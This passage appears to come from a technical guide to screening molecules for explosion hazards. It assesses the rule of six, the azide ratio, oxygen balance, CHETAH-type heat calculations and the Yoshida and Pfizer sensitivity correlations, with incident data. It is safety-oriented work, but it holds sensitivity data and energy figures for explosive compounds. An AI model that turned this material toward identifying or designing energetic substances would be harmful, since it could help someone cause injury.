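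These figures don't reliably estimate the rule's error rate. Tickner and colleagues chose the compounds to compare one test with another, so they wanted plenty of positives. None of the 13 has more than 14 carbons, while many drug candidates have 20 or 30. The rule could do much better on molecules of that size, where one nitro group makes up a small part of the mass. The Koenen test also heats a compound in a steel tube over gas burners, whereas the rule is mostly meant for people handling small amounts. Nobody can say how many hazards the rule misses until someone tests a large, unselected set of compounds with one or more listed groups and sorts the results by carbons per group.

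### The azide ratio

Azides have a rule of their own. UC Santa Barbara's *Synthesizing, Purifying, and Handling Organic Azides* gives it as

(carbon atoms + oxygen atoms) / nitrogen atoms ≥ 3

and stresses that the count takes in every nitrogen in the molecule, not only those in the azide group. Its references include a 1966 textbook on nitrogen compounds by P. A. S. Smith, as well as *Click Chemistry*. Stanford credits a 2005 review of organic azides by Bräse and colleagues. As with the rule of six, the guidance comes without test data.

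The azide ratio also measures dilution, but it is stricter than the rule of six. A molecule with one azide group and no other nitrogen needs nine carbon or oxygen atoms to pass, compared with six carbons under the rule of six. Benzyl azide, a common reagent with seven carbons, passes the rule of six but has an azide ratio of only 2.3, below the required 3. The two rules will also disagree about a range of other small azides.

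Zidovudine, the HIV medicine, shows the disagreement in a larger molecule. Its formula is C₁₀H₁₃N₅O₄. It has ten carbons and one azide group, so it passes the rule of six comfortably. The azide ratio is

(10 + 4) / 5 = 2.8

which is a narrow failure. Two of the five nitrogens cause it. They belong to a ring that also occurs in DNA, neither is bound to another nitrogen, and they have no easy way to form nitrogen gas. Counting only the three azide nitrogens would give 4.7, a clear pass. There is still a case for counting them all, since Pittsburgh lists nitrogen-rich compounds related to guanidine among those that add to the hazard, and a simple ratio cannot tell a guanidine from a DNA base.

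The consequences depend on which version of the rule a programmer picks. The safety sheets state a ratio that includes oxygen, but their handling limits use carbon alone:

| Carbon-to-nitrogen ratio | Guidance from Stanford and UC Santa Barbara |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | May be isolated and stored pure, up to 20 grams |
| Between 1 and 3 | May be isolated, but stored only in cold, dilute solution, up to 5 grams |
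| Below 1 | Never isolated; at most 1 gram, as a short-lived intermediate that the next reaction uses up |

Zidovudine has two carbons per nitrogen, which puts it in the middle row. Patients taking 600 milligrams a day keep a month's supply, 18 grams of dry solid, at home at room temperature. The limits are still useful because they are meant for new azides that nobody has tested, whereas zidovudine's manufacturers know a great deal about it. But a filter that rejected every azide with a carbon-to-nitrogen ratio below 3 would have blocked this important medicine when it was new.

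A ratio of 3 is not a very sharp cutoff. UC Santa Barbara says nonyl azide, with nine carbons and three nitrogens, is the smallest azide its chemists should store pure, but adds that octyl azide, at 2.7, is equally safe in practice. It also says that people can make azides that break the rule and sometimes store them safely. McMaster University's *SOP Azide Chemistry* (2024) calls both the ratio and the rule of six "only a guideline" and requires chemists to consult their supervisor before making any organic azide.

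A molecule can also pass the azide ratio and still be hazardous. 4-Carboxybenzenesulfonyl azide (C₇H₅N₃O₄S), a laboratory reagent, satisfies the rule of six with its seven carbons and has an azide ratio of (7 + 4)/3, or 3.7. It still tested positive in both the Carius tube and the Koenen test. Four of the 11 atoms in the numerator are oxygens, and without them the ratio would be 2.3. More oxygen makes a molecule look safer by the azide ratio but more dangerous by oxygen balance. By the standard formula, which leaves out sulfur, this azide has an oxygen balance of −88, closer to zero than the −100 that HEL Group associates with detonating explosives.

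An azide's stability also depends on what the group is attached to. Stanford notes that azides attached to a double bond, an aromatic ring or a carbonyl group are generally much less stable than those on an ordinary carbon chain. Neither the azide ratio nor the rule of six accounts for this, but a SMARTS pattern could easily detect these attachments.

AstraZeneca uses another measure, the share of a molecule's mass that comes from azide nitrogen, and puts an azide in its lower-risk category only if the share is under 5%. Among the azides that Tickner and colleagues list as potentially explosive, the lowest share is about 11%, for a benzene ring with three heavy bromine atoms, so the limit leaves a safety margin of roughly a factor of two. The three nitrogens in an azide group weigh 42 grams per mole, so a molecule with one azide must weigh more than 840 grams per mole to get below 5%. Most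 medicines weigh less than 500, and the drug zidovudine is at 16%. The limit therefore puts nearly every azide the size of a typical medicine in the higher-risk category. This might be acceptable at AstraZeneca because the category requires precautions and a call to the safety group but doesn't ban the work.

### Ranking and refusing

Oxygen balance flags harmless compounds too often to justify refusal and passes dangerous ones too often to justify approval. Even among compounds with a nitro group, the −200 cut-off flags the antibiotic metronidazole (−126) and the blood-pressure medicine nifedipine (−171), both of which are closer to zero than the nitroindole that exploded. Failing to meet the exemption is therefore no evidence that a compound is explosive, and Mak and de Jong give the same warning about the list of groups. The peroxybenzoate shows that meeting the exemption is poor evidence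 that a compound is not explosive.

Oxygen balance can help rank similar compounds. If a planner proposes 50 compounds from one family of aromatic nitro compounds and the laboratory can test only five, it is reasonable to start with those whose balance is closest to zero, because within such a family the balance roughly follows the heat released. The nitroindole shows that this ranking will contain mistakes. Oxygen balance is of little use when a filter can estimate the heat directly.

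The rule of six is more useful when a molecule fails it than when it passes. A molecule that fails is small for the number of energetic groups it carries, which is a sound reason to escalate it. Failures should be rare in drug research, because very few medicines have two nitro groups, and metronidazole, one of the smallest with a single nitro group, just passes with six carbons. However, the rule is too crude to justify refusing a molecule outright. Azodicarbonamide, a foaming agent for plastics, fails with only two carbons for its azo group, but was negative in the Koenen test. A molecule that passes should keep its alert and still go through the other checks. The hazard score OREOS also treats the rule as one contribution to a total.

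Only the bottom row of the azide table comes close to justifying a refusal. An organic azide with more nitrogens than carbons has very little to dilute its energy, and the universities' advice never to isolate one is unusually firm. The explosive azide that can form when sodium azide reacts with dichloromethane has one carbon and six nitrogens, a ratio of 0.17. This threshold has no published validation either, but a false alarm does less harm here than elsewhere because the filter can refuse only the steps that would concentrate or dry the azide. It can escalate the rest of the plan to a chemist, who can check that the next reaction will use up the azide as it forms.

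## Calculating how much heat a molecule can release

Oxygen balance and the rule of six are indirect measures of a molecule's stored energy. A filter can also calculate that energy from the molecule's structure, even if nobody has made the molecule. Predicting what the molecule would break down into is the hard part. CHETAH, a program from the 1970s that is still sold, assumes the products that would release the most heat, so it calculates the maximum possible heat release rather than predicting the actual amount.

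### The calculation by hand

The calculation starts with the heat of formation, the heat that a compound takes in when one mole of it forms from its elements. Chemists set the value for pure elements, such as graphite or nitrogen gas, at zero. A compound with a positive heat of formation stores more energy than its elements. Water vapour has a negative value, −241.8 kilojoules per mole, because it stores less energy than the hydrogen and oxygen it forms from, and burning hydrogen releases the difference as heat.

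To find the heat of decomposition, a program estimates the compound's heat of formation, chooses the products, subtracts their heats of formation and divides by the molar mass M:

Q = [ΔHf(compound) − Σ n ΔHf(product)] / M

Here n is the number of moles of each product, and Q is positive if the decomposition releases heat.

Nitrobenzene, C₆H₅NO₂, is one of the simplest nitro compounds. Tsang and Domalski give its heat of formation as 17 kilocalories per mole, or 71.1 kilojoules. In CHETAH's scheme, oxygen first takes up hydrogen to form water. Nitrobenzene's two oxygens use four of its five hydrogens, the last hydrogen goes into methane, the remaining carbon becomes graphite, and the nitrogen leaves as gas:

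C₆H₅NO₂ → 2 H₂O + ¼ CH₄ + 5¾ C + ½ N₂

Graphite and nitrogen count as zero, and methane's heat of formation is −74.8 kilojoules per mole, so the products add up to

2 × (−241.8) + ¼ × (−74.8) = −502.3 kJ

and the heat of decomposition is

Q = (71.1 + 502.3) / 123.1 = 4.66 kJ/g

Nitrobenzene's calculated heat release is 4,660 J/g, or about 1,110 calories per gram. CHETAH rates 700 calories per gram (2,930 J/g) or more as a high hazard, so nitrobenzene is far above that threshold. Yet chemical companies make millions of tonnes of it a year, mostly to make aniline, a starting material for plastics and dyes.

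A small part of the excess comes from using the value for nitrobenzene vapour. Evaporating the liquid takes about 55 kilojoules per mole, so the liquid stores that much less energy than the vapour, and its maximum is about 4,200 J/g. The choice of decomposition products accounts for more of the excess. The liquid's maximum is still well above the figure of about 2,400 J/g obtained from the rough practical value of 300 kilojoules per mole for an aromatic nitro group.

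### Heats of formation from fragments

Reference tables list nitrobenzene's heat of formation, but a new molecule has no entry. The usual remedy is group additivity, a method that the American chemist Sidney Benson developed. It divides a molecule into groups, each made up of one atom and its immediate neighbours, and adds a fixed contribution for each group:

ΔHf = Σ n h

where n is the number of groups of one type and h is that type's contribution. Ethanol, for example, has three groups:

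| Group in ethanol | Contribution (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|
| Carbon attached to three hydrogens and one carbon | −42.7 |
| Carbon attached to two hydrogens, one carbon and one oxygen | −33.9 |
| Oxygen attached to one carbon and one hydrogen | −158.6 |
| Total | −235.2 |

The total is within one kilojoule of the measured value. Chemists calculate the contributions from measured compounds. In nitrobenzene, each of the five ring carbons that carry a hydrogen contributes about 13.8 kilojoules, or 69 in all. That leaves about 2 kilojoules for the nitro group and the carbon that holds it, and a program can use that value for a nitro group on the ring of an untested molecule.

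The method works because an atom's nearest neighbours have the most influence on its energy. It ignores more distant atoms, so it underestimates the energy of a molecule in which two bulky groups are crowded together. Strained rings, such as epoxides, need a separate correction.

The *Chemistry Background* documentation for PHOENIX, the open program that imitates CHETAH, gives the typical error of group additivity as 5 to 10 kilojoules per mole. For nitrobenzene that is at most about 80 J/g, less than 2% of the calculated heat release. Missing group values are a bigger problem. In *Prediction of explosibility of self-reactive materials by calorimetry of a laboratory scale*, Sato, Akiyoshi and colleagues (2011) studied 19 mostly commercial substances and could not estimate heats of formation for some of them because the database lacked the groups. New molecules are more likely to contain unusual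 groups. The filter must record a missing group as a failed calculation, because if a program counts it as zero without warning, the result looks as reliable as any other.

### How CHETAH chooses products and rates the hazard

A committee of ASTM, the American Society for Testing and Materials, developed CHETAH in the early 1970s. Its data bank then held about 850 items, some for groups and some for whole compounds. To choose the products, the program solves a linear programming problem, which means finding the best value of a sum under fixed constraints. It looks for the amounts n of the possible products that make

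Σ n ΔHf(product)

as negative as possible, while using up exactly the atoms in the compound.

In nitrobenzene, the oxygen can form water or carbon dioxide. Forming water releases 242 kilojoules per mole of oxygen atoms, and forming carbon dioxide releases 197. But water also uses two hydrogens that could have released 37 kilojoules by forming methane, so the net heat from water is only slightly higher, at 205 kilojoules to 197.

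The program then applies four criteria. The first is the maximum heat of decomposition, q. The second is the difference between the heat of combustion and q, which is small if a compound contains most of the oxygen it needs to burn. The third is oxygen balance. The fourth is an empirical score,

y = 10 q² M / n

where q is in kilocalories per gram and n is the number of atoms in the molecule. These are the original bands, with the results for nitrobenzene:

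| Criterion | Low | Medium | High | Nitrobenzene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of decomposition (kcal/g) | Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 or more | 1.11, high |
| Combustion minus decomposition (kcal/g) | Above 5 | 3 to 5 | Below 3 | 4.8, medium |
| Oxygen balance | Below −160 or above 240 | −160 to −80, or 120 to 240 | −80 to 120 | −162, low |
| Score y | Below 30 | 30 to 110 | Above 110 | 109, medium |

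Nitrobenzene's four results include all three ratings, and two of them are within three units of a boundary between ratings. An error of 3 kilojoules per mole in the heat of formation, which is well within the usual error range for group additivity, would be enough to move y from medium to high.

The committee based the bands for the first criterion on tests of 120 compounds, about half of them sensitive to shock and the rest apparently inert. It recommended treating a compound as shock-sensitive if it rates high on the first criterion or at least medium on the second or third. Nitrobenzene counts as shock-sensitive under this rule.

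### The Bureau of Standards studies

The National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, evaluated CHETAH twice for the Department of Transportation. In the first study, from 1974, Tsang and Domalski reported the committee's own preliminary check on 218 organic compounds. The criteria caught all 83 shock-sensitive compounds. They also produced 16 errors, reported as "about 12%", which is correct only if the errors were false alarms among the other 135 compounds.

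Tsang and Domalski then rated 22 compounds of their own choosing, ranging from explosives to ordinary solvents. Only six got the same rating on all four criteria. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, got a low hazard rating for heat of decomposition and a high one for oxygen balance. The committee's combined rule cleared four of the 22 and flagged acetic acid, acetamide and ethyl chloride as shock-sensitive.

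The calculated heats also rank some compounds in the wrong order of hazard. Lead azide, an explosive used in detonators, came out at about 1,600 J/g, while dimethyl ether, a common spray-can propellant, came out at almost 2,900 J/g. Lead azide's figure is low because lead makes up 71% of its mass and adds nothing to the heat. The error matters because similar azides can form in a robot's metal fittings.

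Tsang and Domalski also compared heats of decomposition with three tests of how easily a substance goes off: a falling weight, a hot metal bath, and a burst of electrical heating in a fine steel tube. From data on more than 50 substances, nearly all explosives, they concluded that heat of decomposition was not an important guide to sensitivity. Several detonators released less heat per gram than TNT, which is much harder to set off. They also cite Davis and Ake, who tried four programs on 31 compounds. CHETAH ranked the compounds by sensitivity least accurately, but all four programs had about the same predictive power.

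The Bureau's most useful comparison, for a filter, was between CHETAH's products and those that chemists had actually observed:

| Compound | Main products observed | Heat with observed products (J/g) | CHETAH's maximum (J/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | Ketene, methane | Absorbs 1,610 | Releases 1,710 |
| Butyl acetate | Acetic acid, butene | Absorbs 440 | Releases 1,250 |
| Di-tert-butyl peroxide | Acetone, ethane | Releases 1,240 | Releases 2,770 |
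| Nitromethane | Water, carbon monoxide, nitrogen and others | Releases 5,130 | Releases 6,330 |

CHETAH's estimate for nitromethane was about 23% too high. Its estimate for the peroxide was more than twice the actual value, because the real products, acetone and ethane, still hold much of the energy. For the two solvents, it predicted that the reaction would release heat, but the observed reaction absorbs heat. CHETAH is therefore most accurate for explosives and least accurate for safe compounds, so the calculated heats of the two groups are closer together than the real ones, which makes the groups harder to tell apart.

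Tsang and Domalski tried to write more realistic rules, for example that a compound with a carbonyl group gives off carbon monoxide. The rules helped with simple hydrocarbons but less with acetone, butyl acetate and butyl chloride, which each break down differently. *A Second Appraisal of Methods for Estimating Self-Reaction Hazards* (Domalski, 1977) describes a further attempt. After consulting several specialists in reaction rates, the Bureau gave up on predicting realistic heats without experimental data.

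Domalski also rated another 22 compounds, all of which the chemical industry regarded as safe from decomposition. Not one was low on all four criteria, and a rule that flags any medium or high rating on the first three would have flagged every one. Domalski's heats of formation give these maximum heats for five of them:

| Compound | Maximum heat of decomposition (J/g) | First criterion |
|---|---|---|
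| Urea, a fertiliser | 560 | Low |
| Glycine, an amino acid | 1,470 | Medium |
| Sucrose, table sugar | 1,600 | Medium |
| Glycerol, a food additive | 1,960 | Medium |
| Acetonitrile, a laboratory solvent | 2,970 | High |

CHETAH gives table sugar about the same score as lead azide. The oxygen in sugar, glycerol and glycine already forms strong bonds, but CHETAH's calculation converts it all to water, which still releases some heat. Acetonitrile scores high because nitriles generally have positive heats of formation. Domalski concluded that CHETAH would probably flag a hazardous compound but would also flag many safe ones.

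### Newer versions and open programs

The Bureau, now called NIST, reviewed CHETAH again at ASTM's request and sold version 7.0 for $350. ASTM (2020) lists version 11.0, which covers more than 1,700 chemicals and uses Benson's method for the rest. It handles single compounds, mixtures and reactions, and estimates flammability limits.

Version 11.0 includes the NASA Lewis program, which calculates the mixture that would form if every possible reaction had time to finish. Tsang and Domalski had already tested a similar program, CRUISE. Like maximising the heat, CRUISE predicted that acetone would release heat, but acetone was observed to absorb it. Such calculations can be wrong because molecules tend to react by the fastest route, which often stops well short of the most stable products.

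The more important change replaces the committee's either-or rule with an overall rating, the energy release potential. This rating combines the four criteria with the number of peroxide bonds to give a single result, high or low. Its developers set the weight of each part by using pattern recognition on a large set of impact-tested compounds.

PHOENIX, which its developers describe as a successor to CHETAH, offers a free version of the heat calculation. *Python Group Additivity (pGrAdd) software for estimating species thermochemical properties* (Wittreich and Vlachos, 2022) presents an open library for adding up group contributions. A laboratory can run such code on thousands of structures without entering each one by hand, but the results are not interchangeable with CHETAH's.

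By default, PHOENIX forms products in a fixed order of priority instead of searching for the products that release the most heat. That order omits methane, so leftover hydrogen becomes hydrogen gas. For nitrobenzene, this lowers the calculated heat release only slightly, from 4,660 to 4,500 J/g. For octane, forming CHETAH's products releases 1,120 J/g, while forming PHOENIX's default products would absorb about 1,800 J/g. PHOENIX's *Hazard API* can use linear programming instead, but if that method fails, the program issues a warning and returns to the fixed order. A filter should save that warning with the calculated heat.

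The two programs also use different limits. PHOENIX rates a compound as a medium hazard from 100 calories per gram and a high hazard from 300, which is where CHETAH's medium band begins. On Domalski's figures, PHOENIX would rate table sugar a high hazard. Its fourth criterion is a search for energetic groups and is unrelated to CHETAH's score y. A laboratory that switches from one program to the other therefore has to set its limits again, even though both programs report "CHETAH criteria".

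### Calculated heats against measurements

In the largest comparison, *Thermochemical stability* (2013), Pasturenzi, Dellavedova and colleagues ran CHETAH on 342 common chemicals and compared its overall rating with results from differential scanning calorimetry (DSC) or accelerating rate calorimetry. They counted a high rating as correct if the compound gave off heat in the test, and a low one as correct if it did not.

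| Class | Compounds | Rated high | Gave off heat | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro compounds | 54 | 52 | 45 | 87% |
| Peroxides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Epoxides | 9 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Aldehydes | 17 | 9 | 6 | 82% |
| Heterocyclic compounds | 53 | 33 | 12 | 60% |
| Nitriles | 16 | 13 | 5 | 47% |
| Amines | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Carboxylic acids | 29 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The overall rating avoids many of the false alarms that Domalski found, since it rated every acid, amine and amide low. These easy cases also make the program look more accurate than it would be on the molecules that are hard for a filter to classify. Agreement was worst for nitriles and for heterocyclic compounds, which have rings containing nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. Most modern medicines contain such a ring, so a pharmaceutical laboratory should expect many false alarms. Some apparent false alarms may be correct,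 because the DSC runs stopped at 300 °C and would have missed any decomposition above that.

Where Pasturenzi and colleagues could compare calculated and measured heats, CHETAH's averages were too high for every class. A program that maximises the heat should overestimate it, but the size of the gap also depends on the measurement. If a DSC sample container leaks, some of the sample evaporates before it can decompose. Evaporation and melting also absorb heat, which can hide part of a release at the same temperature. Real decomposition also often leaves tar, which still contains energy.

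*Significance of Theoretical Decomposition Enthalpies for Predicting Thermal Hazards* (2015) calculates heats of decomposition from simple assumptions about the products. For aromatic nitro compounds in sealed containers, these heats matched DSC results clearly better than earlier models fitted to the measurements did, but they correlated poorly with other data. A calculated heat can therefore be quite accurate for one chemical family under one set of test conditions, including the type of container, and a laboratory should check it against its own DSC results before relying on it elsewhere.

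Sato and colleagues tested CHETAH on a harder task, predicting whether an explosion would travel through a substance in a steel tube. All the substances that exploded, even partially, had calculated heats above 0.3 kilocalories per gram, but so did seven that did not explode. The overall rating missed some hazards. When calculated from measured heats of formation, it was low for ammonium nitrate and the preservative bronopol, which both exploded, and for two peroxides that exploded partially. When calculated from heats of formation estimated by group additivity, it was low for AIBN, which also exploded.

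These results contradict Domalski's expectation that CHETAH would catch the real hazards. AIBN and many peroxides contain a lot of carbon and hydrogen and have only moderate heats of decomposition, so the criteria based on a molecule's own oxygen rate them low. A low CHETAH rating should therefore never cancel a filter's alert for an energetic group.

If the heat of formation is right and no stable product is missing from the list, a molecule cannot release more heat by itself than the calculated maximum. A very low maximum is therefore evidence of safety, but few molecules have one. Even urea, at 560 J/g, is above the lower of the two limits, 500 and 800 J/g, that regulators apply to measured heats. For molecules with an energetic group, the filter can add a more realistic estimate by dividing the heat that such groups typically release by the molar mass. This gives about 670 J/g for a drug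 candidate of 450 grams per mole with one aromatic nitro group.

### Quantum chemistry and machine-learned energies

If a group's contribution is missing, a program can calculate the molecule's energy using quantum chemistry. *Thermochemistry and Chemical Hazard Potential*, from the process-safety consultancy ioMosaic, lists this method alongside group contributions as a way to fill gaps in the data for new molecules. The program approximately solves the equations that govern the electrons to get the total energy of a particular arrangement of atoms. It must then convert that energy into a heat of formation.

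One way to do this is to invent a reaction in which the same kinds of bond appear on both sides, so that most of the errors cancel. For a new nitro compound, R–NO₂, the reaction could be

R–NO₂ + benzene → R–H + nitrobenzene

The program calculates the heat of this reaction, ΔHr. If the heats of formation of the other three compounds are known, the missing one is

ΔHf(R–NO₂) = ΔHf(R–H) + ΔHf(nitrobenzene) − ΔHf(benzene) − ΔHr

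Accuracy depends on how much computing time the laboratory can spare. Density functional theory, the standard method, is typically wrong by 10 to 20 kilojoules per mole and takes from minutes to a few hours for a molecule the size of a typical drug. The most accurate routine methods get within about 4 kilojoules per mole for small molecules but can take days for larger ones. Machine-learned potentials, which are neural networks trained on the results of such calculations, need only seconds. They can be nearly as accurate as their training data for molecules similar to those in that data, but may be badly wrong for other types, which are also the most likely to have missing groups.

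The methods that need less computing are usually accurate enough for this purpose. In a molecule of 300 grams per mole, an error of 20 kilojoules per mole changes the heat of decomposition by only 67 J/g. Treating a solid as a gas, as group additivity normally does, can add more than 300 J/g to the calculated heat, because turning a mole of a typical drug-like solid into vapour takes 100 kilojoules or more. Assuming the wrong decomposition products can add well over 1,000 J/g. Quantum chemistry lets a filter cover more molecules, but it does little to correct CHETAH's overestimates.

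Simulating the decomposition could help predict its products. *A General Neural Network Potential for Energetic Materials* (2025) presents a machine-learned potential for simulating how atoms move as a hot material breaks down. For the materials tested, the simulated products agreed well with quantum chemistry and experiments, whereas an older simulation method had some salts decomposing too early, below about 230 °C. The comparison covers the products but not the heat released, and the materials are ones made for their energy, so the method is promising but unproven for a filter that mostly handles reagents and drug candidates.

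### Why the heat alone does not settle the matter

Even a perfectly accurate heat would not show how easily or how fast a molecule decomposes. Thermal explosion theory explains why. If a sample starts at temperature T and loses no heat, the time before it runs away is roughly

t = c R T² / (Q A E) × e^(E/RT)

where c is again the heat capacity, R the gas constant, A a constant of the reaction and E its energy barrier. Doubling Q halves the time. But for a barrier of 150 kilojoules per mole at 177 °C, raising E by just a tenth makes the time about 50 times as long. The weakest bond often sets the barrier, which explains why its strength was the better guide in Tsang and Domalski's comparison.

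Explosion hazard also depends on how much gas a substance produces, which Sato and colleagues point out is unrelated to its heat of decomposition. They measured 1.9 kJ/g for the foaming agent azodicarbonamide, which did not explode in the steel tube, and only 1.2 kJ/g for AIBN, which did. DSC does not record pressure, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *CHEF Manual* (2020) calls this its key disadvantage. *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems* (Andriani, 2024) treats heat, reaction rate and onset temperature as the minimum that a process designer has to assess.

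An accident at a British pharmaceutical plant in June 2019 shows how these factors can combine. Rowe and Middle (2022) describe the drug intermediate involved, Compound A, in *Investigating a Complex Energetic Decomposition Incident using Kinetic Modelling*. The drug made from it has two functional groups known to decompose energetically. Starting at 244 °C, Compound A released 1,870 J/g in DSC. This is less than the calculated maximum for glycerol and would count as medium on CHETAH's scale.

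Because of this heat, the company had commissioned a wide range of explosives tests. Compound A passed all of them, including the impact, friction, Koenen, gap and time/pressure tests, so it was not a candidate for classification as an explosive. Accelerating rate calorimetry measured an onset temperature of 201 °C, and the dryer ran at about 50 °C, so the margin looked ample.

The plant had made the compound since 2015. During the fifth batch of a campaign, dried powder blocked the outlet of the dryer, and the lump breaker tripped three times. The operators left it on hold for the next shift. One of them noticed that it was warm, though not too hot to touch. About ten minutes later, the powder decomposed, the dryer's main gasket failed, and white dust filled the area. Nobody was seriously hurt. The investigators concluded that friction in the lump breaker had probably started the decomposition,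 which then spread back into the dryer.

The earlier tests had used clean, dry powder. Rowe and Middle's further tests, again by accelerating rate calorimetry, show how much that mattered:

| Sample | Onset of decomposition (°C) | Temperature at which runaway takes 24 hours (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry powder | 201 | 170 |
| With rust | 172 | 158 |
| Slurry in solvent | 141 | 124 |
| Damp with solvent | 141 | 110 |
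| With chloride from an earlier step | 124 | 93 |

Solvent normally makes an energetic compound safer, but here it helped decomposition start at a lower temperature. A calculation for the pure molecule would not show either effect.

The size of the dryer lowered the limit further. Rowe and Middle fitted a model with four reaction steps, three of which speed themselves up as they proceed, and applied it to the plant's 4.9-cubic-metre dryer. Damp powder loses heat slowly, and according to the model, the powder could run away in that vessel above 80.5 °C, about 60 degrees below its measured onset. Pressure relief was not an option, because the dry powder had burst a test cell built for 100 bar and the vent would have been impractically large. The company installed cut-offs that automatically stop the heating at 75 °C and added checks to keep chloride out of later batches.

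## Predicting onset temperature and impact sensitivity

Unlike the makers of Compound A, who had plenty of powder to test, a chemist who has just made a new compound may have ten milligrams, which is enough for DSC but not for the falling-weight test. In 1987, Tadao Yoshida and colleagues in Japan published two formulas that use a DSC result to predict whether a substance will react to a blow or propagate an explosion. *Another Look at the Yoshida Correlation for Predicting Impact Sensitivity* (Margelefsky, 2024) cites a survey in which seven of ten pharmaceutical companies used these formulas.

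A filter has less information than that chemist because there is no sample to test. It has to predict the DSC result, or the sensitivity itself, from the molecule's structure.

### The two formulas and their unit of heat

The Yoshida formulas take the heat of decomposition in calories per gram, but most laboratories now report joules. One calorie is 4.184 joules, so the first step is to divide by 4.184. With Q as the heat in calories per gram and T as the onset temperature in degrees Celsius, the scores are

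impact sensitivity = log₁₀ Q − 0.72 log₁₀(T − 25) − 0.98

explosion propagation = log₁₀ Q − 0.38 log₁₀(T − 25) − 1.67

A score of zero or more predicts that the substance has the property. Both scores rise if the compound releases more heat or starts to decompose at a lower temperature. Yoshida based the limit of zero on 1,3-dinitrobenzene, a compound of borderline sensitivity.

Ethyl phenyldiazoacetate, a laboratory reagent that gives off nitrogen gas when it decomposes, makes a good example. Green, Wheelhouse and colleagues, in *Thermal Stability and Explosive Hazard Assessment of Diazo Compounds*, measured a heat of 539 J/g and an onset of 109 °C. The heat is 128.8 calories per gram, so

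impact sensitivity = 2.11 − 0.72 × 1.92 − 0.98 = −0.26

explosion propagation = 2.11 − 0.38 × 1.92 − 1.67 = −0.29

Both scores are negative, so the formulas predict that the compound is neither sensitive nor explosive. If a programmer forgets to convert the heat to calories and enters 539, the scores become +0.37 and +0.33, and the formulas predict that it is both. This mistake adds 0.62 to every score, so it causes false alarms. Converting a heat that is already in calories subtracts 0.62, which is worse because it hides real hazards.

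A filter can avoid the conversion by using limits in joules per gram. The formulas are equivalent to flagging a compound for impact if its heat is at least

40 (T − 25)^0.72

and for propagation if its heat is at least

196 (T − 25)^0.38

At an onset of 109 °C, these limits are about 970 and 1,050 J/g.

### Why companies made the formulas more cautious

A missed hazard can injure someone, whereas a false alarm from a DSC run usually leads to one more test. Margelefsky reports that several companies therefore changed the slope or intercept of Yoshida's lines until the lines flagged all the known positives, largely ignoring the effect on the negatives.

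Pfizer's version is the best known. It uses the initiation temperature, at which the heat flow first rises measurably above the baseline, instead of the onset temperature. Yoshida's onset is higher because it is the point where the steepest tangent to the peak meets the baseline. Pfizer also reduced the coefficients of the temperature terms by a quarter:

impact sensitivity = log₁₀ Q − 0.54 log₁₀(T − 25) − 0.98

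explosion propagation = log₁₀ Q − 0.285 log₁₀(T − 25) − 1.67

Ethyl phenyldiazoacetate has an initiation temperature of 87 °C, so its scores in Pfizer's version become +0.16 for impact and −0.07 for propagation. This version therefore flags it only for impact.

Papers that use Pfizer's version often describe it as a 25% reduction in the heat term or the heat threshold, but the actual reduction is much larger. These are the limits for impact, with the same temperature in both formulas:

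| Temperature (°C) | Yoshida's limit (J/g) | Pfizer's limit (J/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1,100 | 480 |
| 225 | 1,810 | 700 |
| 325 | 2,430 | 870 |

A programmer who worked from the verbal description would get the wrong line. Copying the equations can also cause errors, because the manuscript by Green and colleagues prints Yoshida's coefficients in Pfizer's formulas. Maule, Razzetti and colleagues (2021) give the correct coefficients in *Thermal Stability Evaluation of Nitroalkanes with Differential Scanning Calorimetry*.

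Pfizer had some evidence for using a more cautious version of Yoshida's impact formula. According to Green and colleagues, Pfizer's chemists applied both versions to peptide coupling reagents, the family that includes HOBt. Yoshida's version flagged none of them. Pfizer's flagged six, of which four reacted to impact and two were false alarms.

The difference was larger for diazo compounds. Green and colleagues applied both versions to more than 40 of them. Yoshida's impact formula flagged none, and Pfizer's flagged all but six. Several of those six contain heavy bromine or chlorine atoms, or a bulky side group, which lower the energy per gram. The team suggests that Pfizer's version is more accurate for diazo compounds, citing the results for coupling reagents. But these are predictions from DSC, so they don't show how many of the flagged compounds would react to a blow.

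Maule and colleagues applied both versions to eight nitroalkanes, a family of reagents and solvents that includes nitromethane. Pfizer's version flagged all eight for both properties, while Yoshida's flagged only some. Maule and colleagues also showed that the onset temperature of 2-nitropropane rose from 233 °C at a heating rate of 1 °C a minute to 309 °C at 10 °C a minute. That increase raises Yoshida's limit for impact from about 1,870 to 2,330 J/g, so a compound could pass just because the laboratory heated it faster. A filter that stores DSC results therefore needs to store the heating rate with them.

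The measured heat can also change whether Yoshida's formula classifies a compound as impact-sensitive. Tosyl azide, a common reagent for making diazo compounds, has reacted in impact tests at 4.9 joules. Green and colleagues list an earlier measurement with an onset of 156 °C and a heat equivalent to about 1,580 J/g, which gives an impact score of +0.07 and correctly classifies the compound as sensitive. Their own measurement has almost the same onset, 158 °C, but a heat of only 1,057 J/g, which gives a score of −0.11 and wrongly classifies it as not sensitive.

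### The Merck re-examination

Margelefsky, a process-safety engineer at Merck, often used Yoshida's correlation and wondered how much data supported it. The original paper is in Japanese and was not available digitally, so Margelefsky obtained a scan and a colleague translated it. The impact formula was based on about 21 substances, of which 15 were sensitive and six were not. Many were high explosives and a few were mixtures. Yoshida invented an averaging method for the one substance that had two separate heat peaks.

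The propagation formula was based on 33 substances, only ten of which did not propagate an explosion. When Yoshida's group later studied organic peroxides, it drew a new propagation line instead of updating the original, which Margelefsky takes as a sign that the original was not very general. Others have since applied the correlation to materials it was never meant for, including the hazardous mixture of sodium hydride and DMSO.

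Margelefsky and Ben Dobson of AstraZeneca then collected compounds with both a DSC result and a falling-weight result. They used journal articles and internal data from Merck, AstraZeneca and Boehringer Ingelheim. They left out mixtures and compounds with very complicated DSC curves, and tried to focus on drugs, intermediates and reagents rather than high explosives. The collection has 382 compounds, of which 70 are sensitive to impact.

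Some of the data sources confuse initiation temperature with onset temperature, so the team had to estimate some initiation temperatures from onsets. The criteria for a positive impact test can vary between companies and even between operators, and some papers report only that a chemist hit the sample with a hammer.

Structures were available for 294 of the compounds, including all 70 of the sensitive ones. The table shows how each rule performed on these, with the false alarms for the full collection in the last column:

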